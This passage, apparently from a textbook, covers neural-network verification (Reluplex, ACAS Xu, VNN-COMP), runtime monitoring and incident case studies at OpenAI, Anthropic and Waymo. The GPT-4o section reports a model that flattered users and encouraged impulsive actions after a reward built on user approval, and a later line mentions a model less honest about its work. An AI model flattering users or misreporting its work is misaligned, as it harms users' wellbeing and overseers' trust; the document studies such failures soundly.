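Even a single scan has far too many altered copies to test if each pixel can change by up to 8 levels of brightness. If the scan shows a 7, a proof that the post office's digit reader classifies every such copy as a 7 would rule out all adversarial examples within that limit.

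### Proving a bound by arithmetic

A network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is small enough to check by hand. Its two neurons use the same activation function as the digit reader's middle layer, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The network's output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

Suppose $y$ must stay below 0.5 whenever $a$ and $b$ are both between 0.4 and 0.6. A tester could try every pair in steps of 0.01, which takes 441 tests, and would find no output above 0.2. But infinitely many pairs lie between the tested ones. Bound propagation covers them all by working out the range of each quantity in turn:

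1. The smallest possible value of $a-b$ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
2. By the same reasoning, $a+b-1$ is also between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.2.
4. Their sum, $y$, is therefore between 0 and 0.4.

This proves that $y$ is below 0.5 for every permitted pair.

Now suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 0.25. The network meets this requirement, because the real maximum of $y$ is 0.2, but a bound of 0.4 can't prove it. The first neuron reaches its maximum of 0.2 only when $b$ is 0.4, and the second only when $b$ is 0.6. Adding the two maximums treats $b$ as if it could have both values at once. When bounds fail to prove a property, the property may be false or the bounds may be too loose.

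Splitting the problem into cases removes the looseness. Each neuron is either active, with a positive sum, or inactive, with an output of zero:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output $y$ | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | $(a-b)+(a+b-1) = 2a-1$ | 0.2 |
| Active | Inactive | $a-b$ | 0.2 |
| Inactive | Active | $a+b-1$ | 0.2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

These cases cover every pair, so $y$ is at most 0.2. One could also cut the range of $b$ into four slices, each 0.05 wide, and repeat the interval calculation in each. In the slice from 0.4 to 0.45, the neurons can contribute at most 0.2 and 0.05, for a total of 0.25. The other slices give the same total, which is just enough.

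Both kinds of splitting get expensive in larger networks. Every extra neuron can double the number of cases, and halving the range of each of the digit reader's 784 pixels would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+0.2)/2$. Putting that line in place of both neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{a-b+0.2}{2} + \frac{a+b-0.8}{2} = a - 0.3 \le 0.3$$

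The $b$ cancels, so the bound falls from 0.4 to 0.3 without any splitting.

### Collision avoidance in 2017

An early success for this kind of proof involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

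Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier checks of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those encounters were a random sample of real ones and none ended in a failure, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was probably below two in a million. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted to prove that certain wrong advice was impossible. With 300 neurons there could be as many as $2^{300}$ cases, so their program, Reluplex, tries to avoid splitting:

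1. It starts from the opposite of the property, for example that the network says "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead, and searches for an input that makes this true.
2. It represents each neuron by two numbers, one before the ReLU and one after, and allows them to disagree for a while.
3. It corrects the disagreements and any numbers outside their bounds one at a time, tightening the bounds as it goes.
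4. If it has had to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.
5. If the numbers all agree, they describe a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest. The table shows some of their results:

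| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In two situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Both proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
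| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network to remove it.

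The time needed depended heavily on the size of the input set. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the five values would alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

### What programs can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. For each problem, a program has to prove that a network has a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that 8 teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 programs and 30 sets.

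The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That figure flatters the field, since nearly a third of the problems concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). Results on particular sets are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
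|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer if every pixel may change by one level of brightness | 123 of 200 |
| Two classifiers of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

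Three programs solved every ACAS Xu problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A neuron needs no splitting if the bounds on its sum are both positive or both negative, and this is probably true of most of VGGNet16's neurons when the change to the image is small enough. Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The ones in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test pictures correctly. The organisers had also removed the easiest problems from that set, so the 123 understates what α,β-CROWN can do with such networks.

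Large language models are also transformers, and one with 10 billion parameters would be about 70 times as large as VGGNet16 and more than 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that tiny changes to the internal representation of the input in GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, would not alter the next word. With a safety factor of 1.5 on their bounds, the researchers certified 54% of samples at one size of change, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the errors they had found and lowered the rate to 40%. Because they relied on trial runs to judge whether the factor was large enough, the result is not a strict proof.

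Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained this way to withstand changes of 2 levels per pixel classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would stay correctly classified under every such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

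### What the proofs leave out

Someone has to write down the property to be proved, and they may write the wrong one. One of the ACAS Xu requirements was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that these were acceptable because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The counterexamples exposed the bad requirement, but if the networks had happened to satisfy it, a proof would not have revealed the mistake.

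Properties are relatively easy to write for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles, for example. Researchers have no similar definition of a handwritten 7, so they usually start from a labelled image and prove that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that these guarantees apply only to small regions around individual points.

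Adding a bar to a 7 turns a few dozen pixels from white to black, so a proof about changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel around a plain 7 doesn't cover the barred one. Such a proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the digit reader mistakes a barred 7 for a 2, a program might well prove that the reader makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

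The changes a proof covers can be extremely small. One set of 100 properties in the 2026 competition covers movements of a robot's camera, and Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the distance. A robot's camera will shake by far more than that. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the properties.

Some researchers use a second network to describe larger, more natural changes. In another set, a generative network slants images of digits, and a verifier must prove that a classifier classifies every slanted version correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 8. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generative network produces, which may differ from those people write.

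The proof also covers only what the model includes. If a faulty sensor reports that an aircraft directly ahead is far off to one side, the ACAS Xu networks can satisfy every property and still give fatal advice. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice, but left for future work whether following it prevents collisions, even with perfect sensors. Researchers can include the aircraft's motion in the proof, but they need a mathematical model of that motion, which somebody has to check against real flights.

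Verification programs can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, judges penalised eight of the 13 programs for at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. One program, ACT, reported all 200 properties in the vision transformer set as proved. The organisers of that set had excluded images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof there was unlikely to be caught. ACT was penalised for ten answers on other sets.

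A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers to test the programs that produce the proofs. Such tests are especially important for the runner-up, Vibecheck, because its developers had an AI model, Claude, write it over two months. None of its answers were penalised. Rounding is another source of error, since many proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. In the longer term, the organisers want programs to output proofs that a separate program can check.

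### How partial proofs help

Despite these limits, defenders of formal verification can argue that a narrow proof removes a whole class of failure. The ACAS Xu proofs rule out a "clear of conflict" advisory for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges, including combinations that rarely occur in flight. No number of tests could do that, so Sifakis's claim that engineers can validate neural networks only empirically is too broad for a system like this one.

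A failed proof can still produce a counterexample. Grese and Pasareanu point out that counterexamples help developers understand a network and that developers can add them to its training data. The 2026 competition included three networks that recognised German road signs with accuracies of 82% to 96%. No program proved any of the 45 robustness properties for them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

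However, methods that need less computation often find the same kind of failure. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that looks for counterexamples with a standard adversarial attack, found 1,007 across the main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. α,β-CROWN's main advantage was therefore in showing that no counterexample existed.

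Testers can also use proofs to decide where to concentrate. Suppose engineers want to show that a collision-avoidance network gives wrong advice in fewer than one encounter in a million. By the rule of three, they need 3 million random encounters without a failure. If a proof covers 99% of the encounters that occur in use, wrong advice can come only from the other 1%. The engineers then need to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 in that 1%, which takes 30,000 tests without a failure. They still have to estimate the 99% from real traffic and sample the remaining encounters in realistic proportions.

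This saving depends on proving the property for a large share of real inputs, which is feasible when the network takes five numbers but much harder when it takes 784 pixels. A new scan of a 7 will almost never be within 8 levels of an old one at every pixel, so the post office could verify the regions around thousands of old scans and still need nearly as many tests on new mail. To cover more inputs, Grese and Pasareanu describe a program that groups similar examples with the same label and verifies the largest region it can around the centre of each group. These regions should be larger than those around single examples, but unusual handwriting can still fall outside them.

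## Detecting faults in a deployed system

Neither tests nor proofs cover all the handwriting that the post office's digit reader will process, so some faults will appear only when it sorts real mail. Engineers therefore keep monitoring a system after its release. The simplest way is to look for symptoms, such as a postcode that doesn't exist or a rise in complaints. This doesn't identify the cause of a symptom, and it can miss faults that produce no visible symptoms.

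A runtime monitor runs alongside the deployed system and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a fault. It works on real inputs in their real proportions, which a test before release can only approximate. But those inputs are unlabelled, so the monitor usually has no correct answers to compare the system's outputs with. Instead, it has to measure something that tends to change when the system fails.

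Few research papers describe such checks. Of the 90 papers that Myllyaho and colleagues reviewed, only 14 reported any check after release. Five described a backup that takes over in an emergency, and four described a monitor that alerts a person. Two papers set limits on inputs and two on outputs, one duplicated important components, and one had several components vote. (One paper used two of these methods.)

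The count probably understates what engineers do. Myllyaho and colleagues point out that many papers cover a system only up to its initial validation. Of the 76 papers without such a check, 13 mainly described a method for validating a system before release. The descriptions also lacked detail. One paper had a monitor that warns a car's human driver when a component shows signs of failure, but the paper did not explain what those signs are.

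### Six simple methods

| Method | What it measures | What triggers an alarm | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on inputs and outputs | Whether a value is allowed | A forbidden value | The program rejects the input or blocks the output |
| Confidence threshold | The network's confidence in its answer | Confidence below a set level | A person or a slower program decides |
| Drift statistic | How far recent inputs differ from the training data | A difference above a set level | Engineers label some recent inputs and may retrain the network |
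| Backup system | Signs of danger or malfunction | For example, an obstacle too close to a car | A simpler system takes over |
| Fixed tests on the live system | Answers to the same questions as before | Worse answers than before | Engineers look for a recent change and undo it |
| User reports | Complaints | An unusual number, or one serious case | Staff investigate |

Limits are the easiest to add. The digit reader could reject any scan that is almost entirely black, and the post office can already reject postcodes that are missing from its directory. Myllyaho and colleagues describe driving software that never moves into a lane while another vehicle is alongside, whatever the main controller proposes. Limits work only for problems that somebody foresaw. No limit would stop the program from reading a barred 7 as a 2, because both the input and the output are acceptable.

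### Confidence thresholds

Networks like the digit reader commonly convert their scores, here $z_0$ to $z_9$, into confidences that add up to 100%:

$$c_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the program reads two barred sevens and gets both wrong:

| Scan | Score for 2 | Score for 7 | Every other score | Confidence in 2 | Confidence in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 60% | 37% |
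| B | 9 | 4 | 0 | 99% | 1% |

If the post office sends every digit with a confidence below 90% to a clerk, the clerk will correct scan A. Scan B will not reach the clerk, so its letter will go to the wrong town.

Confident errors are especially likely on unfamiliar inputs. The formula divides 100% among ten digits and has no option for "none of these", so even a coffee stain gets a digit, sometimes with high confidence. Houben and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks tend to overestimate their confidence, above all on data unlike their training data. They described three kinds of remedy:

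- Engineers can adjust the confidences after training.
- They can train the network to give low confidence on examples that don't belong to any class.
- They can train an autoencoder on normal inputs and raise an alarm when it rebuilds an input badly.

Houben and colleagues considered both the last approach and better estimates of uncertainty promising. But researchers had tested such detectors mostly on networks that give a single label to a whole image. It was unclear whether they would work as well for a car, which has to find many objects in one scene.

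A threshold can still be worthwhile. Suppose the digit reader makes 150 errors on 10,000 digits, and the 90% threshold sends 400 digits to clerks, including 100 of the errors. If the clerks make no mistakes, 50 errors remain in the 10,000 digits, and the overall error rate falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

The post office can't use the confidences to find the remaining 50 errors, because the program was confident about all of them. It needs clerks to label a random sample of the digits that passed the threshold. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about five errors. Labeling costs more than an automatic monitor, but it measures the error rate directly on current mail.

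### Measuring drift

A drift statistic compares recent inputs with the training data. One of the simplest is the population stability index, or PSI. Engineers choose a measurable property of the inputs, such as the darkness of the ink, and divide its range into $k$ bands. If $p_i$ is the share of training inputs in band $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of recent inputs, then

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

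The index is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. Suppose Christmas cards addressed in gold ink make the December mail paler than the training images:

| Ink | Training images | December mail | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| Pale | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.226 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. A PSI of 0.23 is close to the upper threshold, so the post office should probably have clerks label a few hundred of the pale scans to check whether the program still reads them correctly.

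Small samples can cause false alarms. If an engineer compares 100 recent scans with a very large training set in ten bands, the PSI will average about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, because the share of scans in each band varies by chance. With 10,000 recent scans, the average falls to about 0.0009.

The index measures the size of a change in the inputs, not the harm it does. New scanners might make every image slightly brighter, which would raise the PSI even if the program read the brighter images just as well. Now suppose barred sevens rise from one digit in 5,000 to one in 500, and the program misreads them all. If it reads ten million digits a day, these errors rise from 2,000 to 20,000 a day. Yet even if an engineer had thought to give barred sevens their own band, the PSI would be only 0.004.

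Input statistics also can't show that the correct output for a given input has changed. A bank's loan applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last year, but more of them will fail to repay if a recession begins. The population stability index (PSI) would stay at zero while the lending program's predictions got worse.

### Backups that can take over

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. Myllyaho and colleagues note that a monitor that only informs people may be dangerous when the situation demands rapid action. For example, a driver warned one second before a collision can do very little.

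Some systems therefore have what the reviewers call a safety channel, a backup that takes control from the main system. In one of their examples, a sensor detects a vehicle too close in front, and the safety channel overrides the main controller to slow the car. The backup can be a simpler, more robust version of that controller. It usually does less than the main system, so it may not be able to keep the car safe for long, and a person eventually has to take over.

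An exact copy of the main system could take over when a computer breaks down, but it would have the same learned faults.

A backup also needs a trigger, and the car in the example relies on its distance sensor to provide one. If the sensor fails to detect the vehicle in front, the safety channel does not take over.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000. A monitor catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the inputs that the system handles correctly. In a million inputs:

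1. The system fails 100 times, and the monitor catches 90 of these failures.
2. It handles the other 999,900 inputs correctly, and the monitor flags 5% of them, or 49,995.
3. The monitor raises 50,085 alarms, of which 90 are real. That is about 1 in 556.

In general, if $r$ is the failure rate, $c$ the share of failures caught and $f$ the share of good cases flagged, the probability that an alarm is real is

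$$\frac{rc}{rc+(1-r)f}$$

Because good cases are so numerous, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few failures:

| Monitor | Alarms per million inputs | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50,085 | 90 | 1 in 556 |
| Catches every failure | 50,095 | 100 | 1 in 501 |
| Flags 0.5% of good cases | 5,090 | 90 | 1 in 57 |
| Flags 0.01% of good cases | 190 | 90 | About 1 in 2 |

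On ten million inputs a day, the original monitor would raise about 500,000 alarms. At five seconds per alarm, checking them would take almost 700 hours a day, or 87 clerks working eight-hour shifts. They would find 900 failures, and the monitor would miss another 100. Clerks who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one are also likely to stop looking carefully.

The same monitor would be much more useful for a system that failed more often. If the system failed on 1.5% of inputs, as the digit reader does, more than one alarm in five would be real. To judge a monitor, engineers therefore need to know roughly how common failures are, as well as how accurate the monitor is.

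How many false alarms engineers can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that sends a digit to a clerk wastes a few seconds, but a car that braked hard in 5% of harmless situations would endanger the traffic behind it.

Engineers can also watch the total number of alarms instead of investigating each one. If inputs are independent and nothing changes, the number per million will typically vary by about 220 from its average of 50,085. Suppose a new fault makes the system fail on another 1,000 inputs per million. The monitor flags 900 of these inputs, up from the 50 it would have flagged without the fault, so the total rises by 850. That is almost four times the typical variation, which is strong evidence that something has changed, even though any single alarm is still almost certainly false. Engineers would still have to rule out ordinary changes in the mail, which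 could also raise the total.

### Fixed tests and user reports

Engineers can run the same tests every day to see whether the system itself has changed. If the digit reader reads one of 1,000 stored scans differently today, something in the software or the computer has changed. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so its developers have to look for a fall in the average score that is too large to be due to chance.

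Fixed tests can't detect changes in the users. The network will give the same answers for the 1,000 stored scans in December as in June, even if many users have bought gold pens in between. A drift statistic can detect such a change, but it can't detect that somebody has installed the wrong network, because it depends only on the inputs.

User reports can reveal problems that no engineer thought to measure. But people report only what they notice and mind. Someone who never receives a letter may not know that anyone sent it, and a user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain. Complaints can also rise without a new fault, because of a news story or an increase in users.

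### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company saw this as a safety problem because it could affect users' mental health and increase their emotional reliance on the model.

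Before release, the new version's scores on OpenAI's standard test sets were generally fine, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the good scores over the testers' unease and released the update.

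The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it used the users' approval as the oracle, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also made approval part of the training, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

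OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and internal signals, including feedback from users. By Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

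Staff therefore needed about three days to recognise the problem and another two to remove it. This was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people. This fault was probably also unusually easy to notice. If the model had flattered only a few vulnerable users, the problem would have been much less visible in the feedback.

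Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Its 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits this policy, since the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about its work.

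### Three bugs at Anthropic

Users of Claude, the AI model made by the company Anthropic, began complaining about worse answers in early August 2025. Their complaints turned out to have three causes, none of them in what the model had learned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the software that runs the model:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
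| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from 4 September |
| Engineers gave one type of server a wrong setting | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Setting undone on 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the hardware | Late August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Code undone on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

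The third fault had been hidden for months. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word, then drawing one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable word occasionally went missing, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. That bug appeared only with certain model configurations and when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together. It could also come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

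Anthropic used benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and it released changes to small groups of users first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word can correct itself in the next sentence and still get the right answer, so its score doesn't fall.

The routing fault would have been hard to detect in any case because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and Claude normally answers 80% correctly but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points, far less than the test's margin of error of about 2.5 points. Anthropic would need about 60,000 questions to reduce the margin to 0.32 points. At the peak, when 16% of requests went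 to the wrong server, the score would have fallen by 6.4 points. A test of 1,000 questions would have detected that drop, but only if its questions were routed the same way as users' requests.

Users noticed the faults first, but Anthropic couldn't initially tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff did not immediately connect the rise to the change.

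The complaints were confusing because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. This protects users but makes bugs harder to reproduce.

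On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that engineers had found the causes and put a fix in place for each. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and developed tests that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably. It also committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, which should help catch routing errors that a separate test system would miss.

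### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children and had their red lights flashing or stop arm extended. Waymo had far more time than OpenAI or Anthropic to correct its fault, but regulators are still investigating it more than a year later.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars' software has features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on before the children had finished getting on or off. Waymo found that the features and the new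 prediction method caused this behaviour only in combination, much as Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only after engineers had removed an old workaround.

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. The company recognised it only later as the first of a series. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a repair outside its normal schedule. After "successful validation" (the filing's phrase), it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first recorded case. The company formally declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

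People outside the company were finding cases too. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a single Waymo car, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and drove past the bus's stop arm. NHTSA reasoned in its opening notice that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

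The incident in Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the district found 20 cases in the school year that began in August. The cameras worked well as a monitor because they didn't belong to Waymo and the rule violation they recorded was easy to recognize. But they could capture only incidents at buses that had them.

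The software release that Waymo blamed may not explain every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the release reached the cars must have had another cause.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling encounters with school buses. The company declined the Austin district's request to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026.

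Waymo's comparison with people could still be right, but these figures do not show that it is. Its chief safety officer told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, and that Waymo's cars safely met thousands of school buses every week across the country. People also drive many more cars past Austin's buses than Waymo does. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter in Austin for both, which Waymo's national total does not provide.

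One of the later violations shows how a human backup can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

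The software had stopped the car and asked for help, as a cautious design should, so a lower threshold for raising an alarm would have made no difference. The wrong answer came from a remote assistant, who was supposed to be more reliable than the software. Tests of the driving software alone would not have measured how often remote assistants give wrong answers, or whether the images they see show a bus's signals clearly enough.

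Waymo also gathered more data. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met the Austin school district in December 2025 to discuss collecting data on the buses' different light patterns. If the software had trouble recognising some of these patterns, this would be a more familiar kind of learned fault, in which the training data lacked cases that the cars encountered on the road. Neither Waymo nor the investigators have said that this was the cause.

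In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said that every car had the new software (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In reply, Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

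Eight months without a citation is encouraging but weaker evidence than eight months of normal testing. Few school buses run during the summer holiday, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records what it did. NHTSA now has to find out whether the repair was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants.
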